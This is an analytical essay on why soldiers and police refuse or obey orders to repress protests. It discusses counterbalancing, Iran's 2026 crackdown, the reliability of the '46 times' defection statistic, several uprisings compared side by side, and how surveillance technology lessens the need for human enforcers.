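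Paul Johnson (2013), in *Constructing Security*, treats selecting soldiers by ethnicity or religion as a trade-off between internal and external security, because a country with strong enemies needs a large army. A ruler who trusts only a tenth of the population may not find enough soldiers among them to defend the border.

Bahrain went further and recruited abroad. Its royal family is Sunni and most of its citizens are Shia, but few Shia serve in the army or police. For decades the government has hired Sunnis from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen, and given many of them citizenship. When mass protests began in February 2011, these recruits were unlikely to have relatives in the crowd, and some had a different first language from the protesters. Their jobs and right to live in the country depended on the monarchy, so they stood to lose both if it fell.

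Police attacked the protesters' camp at the Pearl Roundabout, in the capital, before dawn on 17 February and killed several people. The authorities soon let protesters return, but security forces cleared the camp again on 16 March, two days after troops from Saudi Arabia and police from the United Arab Emirates arrived. No unit went over to the protesters. Foreign recruits lacked the first reason to refuse, ties to the crowd, and had much stronger financial reasons to obey. But the local Sunni soldiers also stayed loyal, so it is unclear how much recruiting foreigners contributed to the forces' obedience. Few rulers could copy this approach. Bahrain had just over a million people in 2011 and could afford to hire outsiders, whereas a country the size of Egypt would need hundreds of thousands of them.

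### Parallel forces

A ruler can also divide his forces into several organisations with separate commanders, so that if one rebels he can use another against it. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Rulers who do this often take other precautions, such as promoting officers for family ties, moving them frequently and discouraging units from training together.

These precautions make it harder for officers to plot, but they may also make soldiers less willing to face a crowd. Dworschak reports that two 2016 studies, one by Marianne Dahl and one by Philipp Lutscher, linked counterbalancing to more defections. Soldiers in neglected units resent the favoured ones, and commanders find it harder to notice disloyalty when command is divided. But Lutscher found that defections were most likely at low and high levels of counterbalancing and least likely in between.

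Dworschak interprets such figures differently. Some governments have several forces so that each can specialise. India, for example, needs a conventional army to deter Pakistan and lighter units to fight insurgents, and its risk of a coup is low. Dworschak calls this differentiation and predicts that it makes defection less likely, because soldiers with the right training and equipment expect to win and usually have better conditions.

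He tested this on 928 campaign-years from 1981 to 2006, covering 144 armed and unarmed campaigns in 91 countries. His index of specialisation is

$$D = 2\sqrt{j} + \sum_{i=1}^{j} s_i^2$$

where $j$ is the number of separate ground forces and $s_i$ is each one's share of all personnel. A country with a single force scores 3. A country with five forces scores about 5 if the largest has 70 per cent of the personnel and the others divide the rest equally. The index is higher when the forces differ in size, because a small force beside a very large one is more likely to be a specialist unit than a rival army.

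His best-known result is that the predicted likelihood of defection in a given year falls from 76 per cent to 14 per cent as the index rises from 3 to 5. This applies to an otherwise average country with a very low risk of a coup. The model lets the effect of specialisation vary with that risk. Each extra point on the index changes the log-odds of defection by

$$-0.581 + 0.227c$$

where $c$ is a coup-risk score that runs from −4.5 to 7.7 in his data. When $c$ is −4, the change is about −1.49, so each point cuts the odds of defection by more than three-quarters. The table uses his published estimates to calculate predictions for other levels of risk, with everything else at its median.

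| Risk of a coup | One force (index 3) | Medium specialisation (index 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Very low (−4) | 76% | 14% |
| Median (−0.32) | 42% | 16% |
| Very high (7) | 3% | 21% |

In a country with the median risk, specialisation is still associated with less defection, but the difference is less than half as large. The predictions in the right-hand column are close together, and almost all the variation comes from countries with a single force. In the model, soldiers in those countries are least likely to defect where coups are most likely, which is hard to believe. The top and bottom rows lie near the edges of the data, so the 76 per cent probably reflects the shape of the model more than the behaviour of any real army. Defection occurred in 22 per cent of the campaign-years with a recorded answer.

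Dworschak gives a 98 per cent probability that specialisation reduces defection where coup risk is very low, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. But information on defection was missing for 336 of the 928 campaign-years, so the model had to estimate it, and the result weakened somewhat when he left out India. The index counts forces and compares their sizes but does not measure their training. It also correlates fairly strongly (0.54) with the usual measure of counterbalancing, and he separates the two mainly by assuming that governments with little fear of a coup divide their forces for other reasons.

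Both sets of findings can be true. Where coup risk is high, Dworschak's own model suggests that forces that are more divided defect more often, in line with Dahl and Lutscher, though he puts the probability at only 83 per cent. For someone planning a protest, the number of security forces may matter less than whether the force facing the crowd is well paid, well trained and confident of winning.

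### Iran, January 2026

Iran has both rival forces and specialised ones, and it used them against an uprising in January 2026. Protests began on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces. On 8 January the government cut off internet and mobile phone service. That night and the next day, its forces fired on crowds across the country.

Nobody knows exactly how many people they killed. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) disputes the authorities' first figure of 3,117, released on 21 January. By September the Norway-based group had verified the identities of more than 4,200 dead and called this a minimum, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *More than 4,200 Killed in the Suppression of Iran's January Protests*. Of the deaths the group could date precisely, 91 per cent occurred on 8 and 9 January.

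Other counts are higher. Ava Today's *HRANA publishes the names of more than seven thousand people killed* (2026) reports that HRANA, a human rights group in Washington, listed 7,007 names in February. Such totals can include people who were not protesters. The UK Home Office's *Country bulletin Iran* cites an earlier count by a human rights news agency in which 5,858 of 6,221 confirmed dead were protesters. Iran International puts the death toll for the two nights at more than 36,500, about five times as many as the longest list of names.

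A United Nations fact-finding mission declined to give a total death toll in September 2026. It had strong grounds to believe that the toll was significantly higher than the official figure, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN: Iranian Authorities Committed Crimes Against Humanity* (2026). Even the government's figure would make this one of the deadliest crackdowns on protest in decades, and carrying it out required a very large number of people to obey orders to shoot.

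Those people came mostly from forces built for the purpose. Amnesty International's *Right to Protest* names the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), its volunteer militia the Basij, the police and plainclothes agents. Good Authority's *Why Iran's conscript army didn't side with protesters* recounts that the new Islamic government created the IRGC after the 1979 revolution to protect itself from the old regime's supporters and armed opponents. It adds that rulers often fill such parallel forces with the soldiers most likely to stay loyal and give them better pay and equipment. Ynet's *Cracks behind the uniforms* puts the IRGC at about 290,000 members and the active Basij at up to 700,000. In Sanandaj, a mainly Kurdish city, witnesses quoted in the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Unreported Atrocities* (2026) said the government had also brought in militia fighters from Iraq.

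Most reports of refusals rest on a single source. A Kurdish rights group said the authorities had arrested dozens of security officers in the city of Kermanshah for refusing to fire, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Regime Defections Mount Amid Crackdown, Trump Threat*. Fox News' *Iranian soldier sentenced to death for refusing to fire on protesters* relays a claim by the Iran Human Rights Society that a young soldier, Javid Khales, received a death sentence after he refused to shoot. Few details of his case are available. The IRGC's intelligence branch said on 10 January that it was dealing with "possible acts of abandonment". This is better evidence that commanders were worried than that many men had left.

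These reports, if true, describe individuals and small groups whom the authorities quickly arrested. No major unit is known to have changed sides. RUSI's *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?*, an analysis from a British defence institute, found few credible signs of high-level defections and little evidence that the government had needed to rely heavily on elite IRGC units. Quiet shirking may have been much more common than outsiders know, because the communications shutdown lasted nearly five months.

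The shutdown may have discouraged refusal. A guardsman in one city could not easily learn that officers in another had refused to fire, so he had little reason to think that others would join him. IRGC and Basij members also had several of the usual motives to obey. They owe their positions to the Islamic Republic and could expect harsh treatment if it fell, and after 9 January many of them had taken part in killing protesters.

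The regular army, known as the Artesh, seemed more likely to break away. It relies on conscripts and, according to The Soufan Center, had refused to help suppress earlier uprisings, saying its job was to defend the nation. Ynet disputes this and says the army has taken an active part in suppression in recent years. In January the army declared its support for the government's effort to restore order. An opinion article at Iran International argues that the army would turn on the government only if it believed it could defeat the IRGC and survive the Islamic Republic's fall.

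Ynet reports that Iran's army guarded sensitive sites, which freed the IRGC to confront the crowds. Most of the army's conscripts therefore probably never had to decide whether to shoot. A ruler with enough specialised forces can give his least reliable soldiers work they have no reason to refuse.

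## How much defection decides the outcome

Writers on civil resistance often repeat that a nonviolent campaign is 46 times more likely to succeed if the security forces defect. Nepstad (2012) cited the figure in arguing that defections are a key factor in whether such movements win. The figure, which is easy to misread, comes from the 2008 article in which Chenoweth and Stephan first presented their data.

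### What "46 times" means

Chenoweth and Stephan analysed 94 nonviolent campaigns separately from 173 violent ones, treating each campaign as one observation. They recorded defection as a yes or a no. A yes required "large-scale, systematic breakdowns in the execution of a regime's orders" at any time up to the campaign's end, so a few soldiers slipping away did not count. They also controlled for government violence, sanctions, foreign help to either side, the level of democracy, the campaign's length and the Cold War.

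Among nonviolent campaigns, the estimate for defection was 46.5. Among violent ones it was 2.1, which could easily be due to chance. Both numbers are ratios of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{success with defection})\,/\,P(\text{failure with defection})}{P(\text{success without})\,/\,P(\text{failure without})} = 46.5$$

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Leaving aside limited successes, a campaign with a 20 per cent chance of winning has odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 46.5 gives 11.6 to 1, or a 92 per cent chance, which is less than five times the original chance. A campaign that started at 50 per cent would rise to 98 per cent, about double. Only a campaign that started at about 2 per cent or less could become 46 times as likely to succeed, because no probability can exceed 100 per cent.

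The article's other percentages limit how much higher the success rate could have been among campaigns with defections. Of every 100 nonviolent campaigns, 53 succeeded, and about 52 per cent of those successes involved defections, which makes roughly 28 successes with a defection and 25 without. Even if all 47 unsuccessful campaigns had faced loyal forces, so that every campaign with a defection succeeded, 25 of the 72 campaigns without one would also have succeeded, or 35 per cent. On these figures, campaigns with defections succeeded less than three times as often as those without.

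Almost half the victories came without large-scale disobedience by soldiers and police. Chenoweth and Stephan suggest that other kinds of support for the government, such as the loyalty of civilian officials, can collapse while the security forces still obey orders. They give many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe as examples.

A ratio as large as 46 also means that very few failed campaigns in the data can have had a defection, so the estimate depends on a handful of cases. The table uses invented but realistic counts of 50 successes (26 with a defection) and 30 failures. It leaves out limited successes and the model's other variables.

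| Failures with a recorded defection | Success rate with defection | Success rate without | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 30 | 96% | 45% | 31 |
| 2 of 30 | 93% | 46% | 15 |
| 6 of 30 | 81% | 50% | 4 |

Recoding a single failed campaign halves the ratio but barely changes the success rates. A coder would make this kind of change by counting the stalled army columns in Beijing in 1989 as a large-scale breakdown. The success rates are therefore the better guide, and in all three rows they are still much higher for campaigns with a defection.

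Chenoweth and Stephan have corrected the tables in their 2011 book, so estimates of defection's effect quoted from the original edition may be out of date.

### How campaigns end

In *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, a study from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016) report that violent uprisings last on average about two and a half times as long as nonviolent campaigns. Widespread defection ends a nonviolent campaign relatively quickly and substantially improves its chances of success. Brutal repression can also end one quickly. They count both desertion and shirking as defection, so their finding covers soldiers who stood by as well as those who left.

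If campaigns end sooner both when security forces refuse orders and when they obey brutally, many of the long ones are probably those in which the government has kept its forces but not used them fully. This supports the view that security forces matter a great deal, since their behaviour seems to decide whether a campaign succeeds or fails.

In *A long walk to freedom?*, Williamson (2018) studied 250 campaigns between 1945 and 2006 and found that nonviolent ones become less likely to succeed the longer they last. Williamson attributes this to participants gradually leaving and defections becoming less likely. The protests that toppled governments in Serbia, Georgia, Kyrgyzstan and Ukraine between 2000 and 2005 each lasted a few months at most. Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (2026) describes a newer study, led by Ilker Kalin, that finds nonviolent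 movements succeed sooner than violent ones.

But time itself may not make soldiers more loyal. Armies inclined to refuse orders often do so in the first weeks, and those campaigns end. Campaigns still going a year later mostly face forces that were always going to obey.

### What case comparisons add

In a 2011 book, Nepstad compared three successful uprisings with three failed ones against similar kinds of government (East Germany with China, Chile with Panama, and the Philippines with Kenya) and concluded that defection was a key factor. Terence Lee, in *Defect or Defend*, compared the Philippines in 1986 and Indonesia in 1998, where soldiers abandoned the ruler, with China in 1989 and Burma in 2007, where they did not. Zoltan Barany, in *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why*, covers cases from Iran in 1979 to the Arab uprisings and argues that anyone who knows enough about an army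 and its country can often make a good guess at what the generals will do.

These studies can show sequences of events that a yes-or-no code leaves out. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet lost a referendum on his rule in October 1988, and the air force commander told reporters he had lost before the government admitted it. The members of the junta then refused Pinochet the emergency powers he wanted, and nobody had to disobey an order to shoot. Holger Albrecht and Dorothy Ohl add that commanders and their subordinates face different choices, so an army's commanders can stay loyal while its lower ranks disintegrate, as happened in much of Syria's army.

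The case studies are weaker evidence of how often defection decides outcomes than they appear to be when taken together. Nepstad's, Lee's and Barany's books all cover China in 1989, and the Philippines and Burma each appear in more than one of them. The three books' agreement about Tiananmen Square therefore doesn't amount to three independent tests. The scholars also chose their cases knowing how each had ended.

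### Soldiers can see who is winning

If soldiers abandon governments they expect to fall, the strong association between defection and success could appear even if defection had no effect. For example, a president's party might split and his ministers might start moving money abroad. If his guards then stopped turning up for duty and he fled two days later, a dataset would record a defection and a success, though he might have fled anyway.

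Hindsight can make the association look even stronger. Officers who hesitated have good reason to say so after a campaign wins, and historians collect their stories, but after a campaign loses, the government hides refusals and the people who refused keep quiet. The video of Xu Qinxian's court martial, for example, became public 36 years after he refused to lead his troops into Beijing. If six of the 30 failed campaigns in the table really had a defection but coders found only one, the odds ratio would appear to be 31 when it was really 4.

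In some cases the defection and the success are the same event. In Algeria in 2019, Bouteflika resigned within hours of the army renewing its demand that he go. The army's withdrawal of support arguably caused his fall, but it was also the way he was removed. In such cases, the correlation between defection and success shows little about whether protesters could have won another way.

Some other factor may also cause both defections and a campaign's success. Neu (2018) found that larger campaigns make military defections more likely, and large crowds put pressure on governments in other ways too. Holmberg cites research by Sutton and colleagues in which movements that had organised beforehand were more likely to grow after repression and to provoke defections. Crabtree and Holbein have criticised the comparison of peaceful and violent campaigns for leaving out such factors, and estimates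 of defection's effect are open to the same objection.

Chenoweth and Stephan acknowledged in 2008 that their design could not establish causation because it did not account for timing. It could not distinguish a mutiny on the first day of a campaign from one an hour before the president fled.

### What better timing could settle

Researchers would need to date each refusal to the day, or to the hour in fast uprisings. They could then compare these times with when crowds peaked, ministers resigned and the ruler decided to leave. If most refusals came after the ruler had begun negotiating his exit, defection would be mainly a result of his defeat. If they came while he was still giving orders and most elites supported him, the case that defection helped cause his fall would be much stronger.

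Dates alone would not show whether defection decided the outcome, because soldiers may foresee a collapse that historians can't see in the records. It would help to measure what informed people expected at the time, for example by the price of the government's bonds or the number of senior officials who had sent their families abroad. The most convincing evidence would be refusals that came as a surprise and were followed by a rapid collapse.

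Researchers could also compare the outcomes of protests in two cities where a duty roster drawn up beforehand had assigned a locally recruited unit to one and an outside unit to the other. The crowds would then face different chances of refusal for reasons unrelated to their own strength. To reduce the effect of hindsight, coders could work from documents written before the outcome was known.

### Four uprisings compared

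The four cases below show how much depends on who refuses and what they do next.

| Case | Who refused | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia, 2000 | Police and a special unit | President conceded to an elected successor |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | The army command, while police kept shooting | Prime minister fled, civilians formed an interim government |
| Myanmar, 2021 | Thousands of individuals but no major unit | The army kept power and armed conflict spread |
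| Madagascar, 2025 | One army unit, then others | President fled and a colonel took over |

In Serbia, President Slobodan Milošević lost an election to Vojislav Koštunica on 24 September 2000, but the electoral authorities called for a second round. Miners at Kolubara, whose coal supplied much of the country's electricity, went on strike. On 4 October police sent to the mine let thousands of the strikers' supporters through their lines. That night Zoran Đinđić, an opposition leader, met Milorad Ulemek, the commander of the Red Berets, a secret police unit, and Ulemek agreed that his men would not attack. Hundreds of thousands of people filled Belgrade the next day. Police fired tear gas outside parliament and then gave way. Milošević conceded on 6 October.

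Ulemek made his promise before the crowd had taken parliament, so he was not just accepting a result. Yet Milošević had already lost an election and was losing control of the power supply, which made him risky for any officer to support. The refusal probably determined how many people died and how soon Milošević fell, but he might not have been able to govern for long even with loyal police.

In Bangladesh, protests began in July 2024 over a quota that reserved government jobs for descendants of independence war veterans. The police and supporters of Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina's party attacked the protesters, and soldiers helped enforce a curfew. The United Nations human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died by mid-August. The protesters began to demand Hasina's resignation. On the night of 4 August, after one of the bloodiest days, the army chief, General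 Waker-uz-Zaman, decided with his commanders that soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. The next day, crowds marched on Hasina's residence, and she left for India by helicopter.

Waker-uz-Zaman was related to Hasina by marriage, and his soldiers had been enforcing her curfew two weeks earlier, so it is unlikely he had simply been waiting for a chance to drop her. The size and persistence of the protests seem to have changed his mind, and once he refused, she had no force left that could hold Dhaka. Police in parts of the city were still shooting people on the day she fled. Bangladesh is good evidence that an army's refusal can be decisive even when the police obey, though the general was responding to pressure that might have brought her down anyway, more slowly.

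Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021. Doctors, railway workers and civil servants walked out, and crowds protested in the cities. Within weeks, some police crossed into India to avoid shooting protesters. Several thousand police and soldiers eventually deserted, most of them alone or in small groups. Security forces had killed hundreds of people by April, and many protesters took up arms. The campaign did not restore the elected government.

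The protests in Bangladesh succeeded after the army chief told the ruler that his troops would stay in barracks. That could not happen in Myanmar, where the army chief was the ruler. Soldiers there who wanted to help the protesters had to break with their own commanders. Thousands left separately, but enough battalions stayed loyal to keep the generals in power.

In Madagascar, protests over power and water cuts began in September 2025. On 11 October, the military unit CAPSAT, which had helped bring President Andry Rajoelina to power in 2009, refused orders. Rajoelina fled, parliament voted to impeach him, and CAPSAT's Colonel Michael Randrianirina took office as president on 17 October, promising elections within two years. Days later, young organisers complained that Randrianirina had appointed a prime minister without consulting them.

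If the protesters' goal was Rajoelina's departure, a researcher coding the case could record both a defection and a success. The unit's refusal clearly mattered, because the gendarmes had been containing the protests until then. But the soldiers did much more than refuse, and their decision left a soldier in charge. Counting the case as proof of citizens' leverage would credit the protesters with that decision.

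### Governing with the people who defected

Until recently, researchers paid far more attention to how defection helps campaigns than to what defectors do afterward. In the 2013 webinar *Civil Resistance and Military Dynamics*, Nepstad noted how little was known about the long-term consequences of defection. Sean Paul Ashley has since studied governments that came to power through nonviolent revolutions between 1945 and 2013 (*Journal of Peace Research*). Where security forces had defected, later coups and civil wars were significantly more likely, and the new governments were less democratic. Ashley argues that defectors have their own motives for intervening again, and the weapons and opportunities to do so.

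In Serbia, for example, Ulemek, the Red Berets commander whose restraint had helped the opposition win, kept his unit and his connections to organised crime. In November 2001 the unit blocked a main road in Belgrade to protest arrests of war crimes suspects. In March 2003 one of its members shot dead Đinđić, who had become prime minister, and a court later convicted Ulemek of organising the murder.

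Neu distinguishes united defections, in which commanders take the whole army over to the opposition, from fractured ones, in which some soldiers defect and others stay loyal. A united army can more easily demand bigger budgets and unelected posts. After Mali's army arrested President Moussa Traoré in 1991, it set up a council of 17 officers to run the transition. In Bangladesh in 1990, junior officers turned against the military ruler, Hussain Muhammad Ershad, while senior ones stayed loyal. The army was too divided to control what followed, and a civilian government established oversight of it.

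The pattern is only a tendency. Neu reports that Mali's opposition forced the officers to bring civilians into the interim government, and the country held elections in 1992. Bangladesh's army acted together in 2024, yet civilians led the interim government. Rival units of a fractured army may also fight each other, a danger Neu plays down. Ashley's finding on civil war is a reason not to treat a split as the safer outcome.

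Ashley's results have their own problem because armies do not defect at random. An army that has intervened in politics before, as CAPSAT had, may be more likely both to abandon a president and to overthrow his successor. Some of the later instability could therefore come from the kind of army a country has, and would have occurred even if the soldiers had stayed loyal during the revolution. This matters less for a movement choosing what to do than for a theory, since either way the movement has reason to be wary of the officers who helped it win.

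### Has refusal become rarer?

Chenoweth's more recent view is that fewer defections explain much of the falling success rate. That requires defections to have become less frequent, and Holmberg provides some evidence that they have. Security forces defected in 24.9 per cent of nonviolent campaign-years from 1945 to 1999 but in 13.5 per cent from 2000 to 2013. If each campaign-year were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the fall would run from about 4 to 19 percentage points. Years of the same campaign resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is greater.

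No one seems to have published defection rates by decade. Holmberg shows that refusal was less common after 2000 than in the previous half-century as a whole, but his earlier period combines the 1990s with the much quieter 1950s, and his later one ends before most campaigns of the 2010s had begun or finished. It is therefore unknown whether refusal has become rarer since the 1990s.

Defections became slightly more frequent after 1999, but the number of campaigns grew so much faster that the share of campaign-years with a defection fell. Holmberg's percentages imply about 62 campaign-years with a defection in the 55 years to 1999, or 1.1 a year, and 23 in the next 14 years, or 1.6 a year. Many new, weak campaigns would produce this pattern even if soldiers had not become more obedient.

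The coding rules may also affect the trend. NAVCO 2.1 counts security forces as defecting when they publicly announce support for a campaign, which can include police refusing orders to crack down. If a campaign is otherwise well documented and coders find no sign of defection, they record that none took place. Quiet shirking will often be recorded as no defection, and it may have become more common as governments got better at punishing open dissent.

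Even a real decline in defections could explain only part of the fall in the success rate. Suppose that campaigns win 95 per cent of the time with a defection and 35 per cent without one, rates close to those implied by the 2008 article, and that defection causes the whole difference.

| Share of campaigns with a defection | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 65% |
| 30% | 53% |
| 15% | 44% |
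| 0% | 35% |

Half of the campaigns in the 1990s would have needed a defection to produce that decade's success rate of 65 per cent. If that share had then fallen to 27 per cent, in the same proportion as in Holmberg's data, the success rate would have dropped to 51 per cent, which accounts for less than half of the recorded fall. Even with no defections at all, the rate would have been 35 per cent, still higher than the actual rate for the 2010s.

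This calculation already gives defection as much credit as possible, because it assumes that none of the association between defection and success comes from soldiers abandoning governments that were about to lose. Campaigns without a recorded defection must therefore have become less successful too, unless many of the earlier victories depended on shirking that nobody recorded. In Holmberg's later period, at least 13 of the 37 successful campaign-years had no defection recorded that year.

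Researchers could use the dataset that Dahl and colleagues published in 2026 to calculate a refusal rate for each decade from 1970, counting shirking separately from open side-switching. The data end in 2013, so someone would have to code another decade of campaigns to find out whether refusal declined when the success rate was lowest.

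## How far enforcement already runs without human personnel

Soldiers and police can refuse only the work a government needs them to do, and machines now do some of that work. Automated enforcement means using machines to detect, disperse, arrest or use force on people, so that fewer humans have to agree to each act. The term can cover a camera that helps a detective identify someone, a drone an officer steers from a van, and a weapon that picks its own targets.

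Assistive tools, such as face-matching software, let each officer do more, but the officer still makes and carries out the decision. Remote operation also keeps an officer in charge, but at a distance from the crowd. Autonomous systems act without further approval once someone has switched them on. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026), an explainer from a Turkish broadcaster, describes autonomous weapons as ones that select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. A drone whose pilot decides when to fire is therefore not autonomous, however advanced it is.

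### The steps of enforcement

A government that wants to stop a protest has several jobs to do, and machines have got much further with some than with others.

| Step | What machines do | What people still do | Do those people face the crowd? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting plans | Search posts, flag travel by listed people | Decide whom to list and how to respond | No |
| Identifying people | Match faces and number plates to names | Check matches, choose whom to punish | No |
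| Blocking communication | Filter posts, cut connections | Order a shutdown and carry it out at network companies | No |
| Dispersing | Drop or fire tear gas under remote control | Aim and fire, push people back, hold the street | Most do |
| Arresting | Show officers where to find someone | Seize people and take them away | Yes at a protest, no at someone's home |
| Detaining | Watch cells, track people through ankle tags | Guard, question and sentence | No, but guards face prisoners |
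| Using lethal force | Steer and aim weapons, and sometimes select targets in war | Give the order and, against crowds, fire | Usually |

Even before computers, detecting plans and identifying opponents took a great many people, most of whom never faced a crowd. East Germany, a country of 16 million, had about 90,000 secret police employees and well over 100,000 informers in 1989. Software can now do much of their reading and watching. But clearing the streets of Leipzig was a job for men with batons and rifles, not for informers.

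### Watching people in China

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) describes China's Golden Shield Project, a police system that began with population databases, including a list of people whom the authorities consider a threat to stability. Terminals in hotels, internet cafés and stations scan identity cards and report where listed people go. Software also searches websites for keywords and alerts local police to signs of unrest. Later phases added street cameras and facial recognition.

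A local official told Xu that the system automatically notifies the police when a listed petitioner, someone who takes complaints to higher authorities, books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital. No person has to decide to raise the alarm, but the police still have to send officers to the station to stop the petitioner. A couple of officers can do this, whereas stopping the same petitioner in a crowd of thousands might take hundreds.

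*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that facial-recognition surveillance reduces unrest. The study used news reports to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and searched almost three million government contracts for police purchases of facial-recognition technology. Comparing unrest in places with more and less of the technology would be misleading, because police buy more of it after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter.

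To get around this problem, they used the weather. Extreme weather can cause hardship that leads to protest, and the weather also affects how easily people can gather and how easily police can reach them. The researchers built a measure of unrest-prone conditions from 18 weather variables, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. They then tested whether these conditions led to less unrest where police already had more facial recognition. In standard deviations, their main estimate is

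$$\text{effect of unrest-prone weather on unrest} = 0.92 - 0.23A$$

where $A$ is how far the police's accumulated facial-recognition contracts are above the average. At the average, the effect is 0.92. One standard deviation higher, it is 0.69, a quarter less. When the researchers used a combined measure of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by more than half. Cameras on their own made no clear difference.

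Other checks support the idea that police use of the technology explains the result. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably isn't just due to some local governments being richer or keener on technology. Accounting for police hiring barely changed the result.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The estimated reduction is a quarter, with a 95 per cent interval from almost nothing to about half. The average prefecture had 2.4 events every three months, with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few very restive places could strongly influence the estimate. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, although the pattern was similar for demands and threats. Police forces that buy a lot of software may also do other things that the data do not capture, such as recruiting informers. Beraja and colleagues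 say that they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

The staffing figures are more relevant to refusal. In the year after Chinese police bought facial recognition, they hired significantly fewer people, and more of the recruits had desk jobs instead of patrol jobs. Facial recognition thus seems to replace some patrol officers. But the figures cover only new recruits, and China's police forces are still enormous.

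### More arrests, and more spending on police

Xu's results show why surveillance may not reduce the overall effort that goes into repression. Xu compared changes in spending between prefectures that completed the first phase of the Golden Shield by 2005 and those that completed it later. Early completion raised spending on public security by between 4 and 12 per cent, depending on the method, while spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly. Xu's explanation is that a government that can identify its determined opponents can lock them up instead of having to keep everyone fairly content.

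To estimate the effect on arrests, Xu used a later phase that introduced street cameras to about 660 pilot counties in three waves. Each pilot county gained roughly 0.1 political prisoners a year compared with other counties, an increase of about three-quarters over the average of 0.13. That amounts to about 60 extra known prisoners a year across all the pilot counties, and the list Xu used surely misses many others. Past arrests did not predict which counties the authorities chose, which makes it more likely that the cameras caused the rise. By 2017 the gap had closed. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that the remaining ones had learned to hide, but could not test either idea.

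The rise in spending and the fall in hiring are compatible. A police force can spend more on equipment while recruiting fewer patrol officers, and Xu's spending data end in 2007, years before the purchases that Beraja and colleagues studied.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, argues that research on surveillance and protest has produced inconsistent findings partly because it treats different technologies as one. The paper distinguishes visible cameras, which make people more careful where they might be watched, from facial recognition, which lets the authorities intervene against organisers before a protest grows. This distinction fits the finding that cameras alone did little in China. It fits less well with *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), which describes surveillance as a "digital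 scarecrow" whose mere existence seems to suppress unrest, because if fear of being watched were enough, cameras should have had some effect without the software.

The strongest studies all concern China, where a single party controls the police, the courts and most of the media. Governments elsewhere have bought similar equipment but may not get similar results. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) reports that Nigeria has spent more than $470 million on systems that connect cameras, number-plate readers and facial recognition to control rooms. Researchers at the Institute of Development Studies examined installations in several African cities and found little evidence that the cameras reduce crime, which is their official purpose.

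### Punishing protesters after they go home

Once police can identify people from video, they can let a demonstration finish and punish the participants later. Georgia has tried this on a large scale. According to *From Georgia to Serbia, Surveillance is Being Weaponised Against Dissent*, a report by the investigative journalism network BIRN, the authorities bought 30 Chinese-made cameras with facial recognition in December 2024 for about 85,000 lari (€27,000). One protester, Chanturia, has received 74 fines of 5,000 lari each since February 2025. The total, 370,000 lari, is more than four times the price of the cameras.

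No police officer had to confront Chanturia in the street to impose these fines. But he told BIRN that he does not intend to pay and appeals to the courts to delay matters. In October 2025, Georgia's parliament replaced fines for blocking roads and covering faces at protests with up to 15 days' detention, which requires police to arrest people and guards to hold them. Demonstrators were still marching in spring 2026.

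Officials can also choose not to punish protesters whom facial recognition could identify, as happened in Hungary. CIVICUS's *Facial recognition the latest weapon against civil society* describes a law of March 2025 that effectively banned the country's Pride events and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. That June, tens of thousands marched through Budapest, and in July the police announced they would take no action against the marchers. Cameras could have helped police identify many of them, but officials would still have had to issue the fines, and competitive elections were due the following year.

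Moscow police have used facial recognition in the metro to intercept people on their way to demonstrations, including dozens on one day in June 2022. They stopped each person among ordinary passengers, with no sympathetic crowd to protect them or argue with the officers.

Acting on such lists at scale takes many people, as it did in Xinjiang, in western China. The region's Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from checkpoints, phones and cameras to flag people as suspicious. According to a leaked government bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region during one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and put another 706 in criminal detention. Large numbers of police and guards had to collect and hold them. Most of the detainees were Uyghurs and other Muslims whom China's government had described for years as potential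 terrorists, and few cases of officers refusing are known.

### Cutting people off

Blocking communication already needs very few people. On the night of 27 January 2011, Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect their customers, and most of the country was offline within an hour. The few officials and engineers who had to comply were far from Tahrir Square. The shutdown did not require AI, and it failed to stop the protests. Huge crowds overwhelmed the police the next day.

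Filters can delete messages that contain forbidden words without a person reviewing each one. Xu reports that Golden Shield software can attack websites remotely and plant fabricated posts in online discussions. A complete internet shutdown, like Iran's in 2026, is cruder and harms the economy, including businesses that support the government.

### Drones, turrets and robots

In the documented cases where drones have used force on protesters, officers or soldiers controlled them and many more stood nearby. In 2018, Israeli forces began dropping tear gas from drones on Palestinians protesting at Gaza's border fence. Soldiers with rifles also lined the fence, and on 14 May that year they killed about 60 people. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching towards Delhi. Some farmers flew kites to entangle the drones. Police relied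 mainly on lines of officers and concrete barriers to keep the marchers back.

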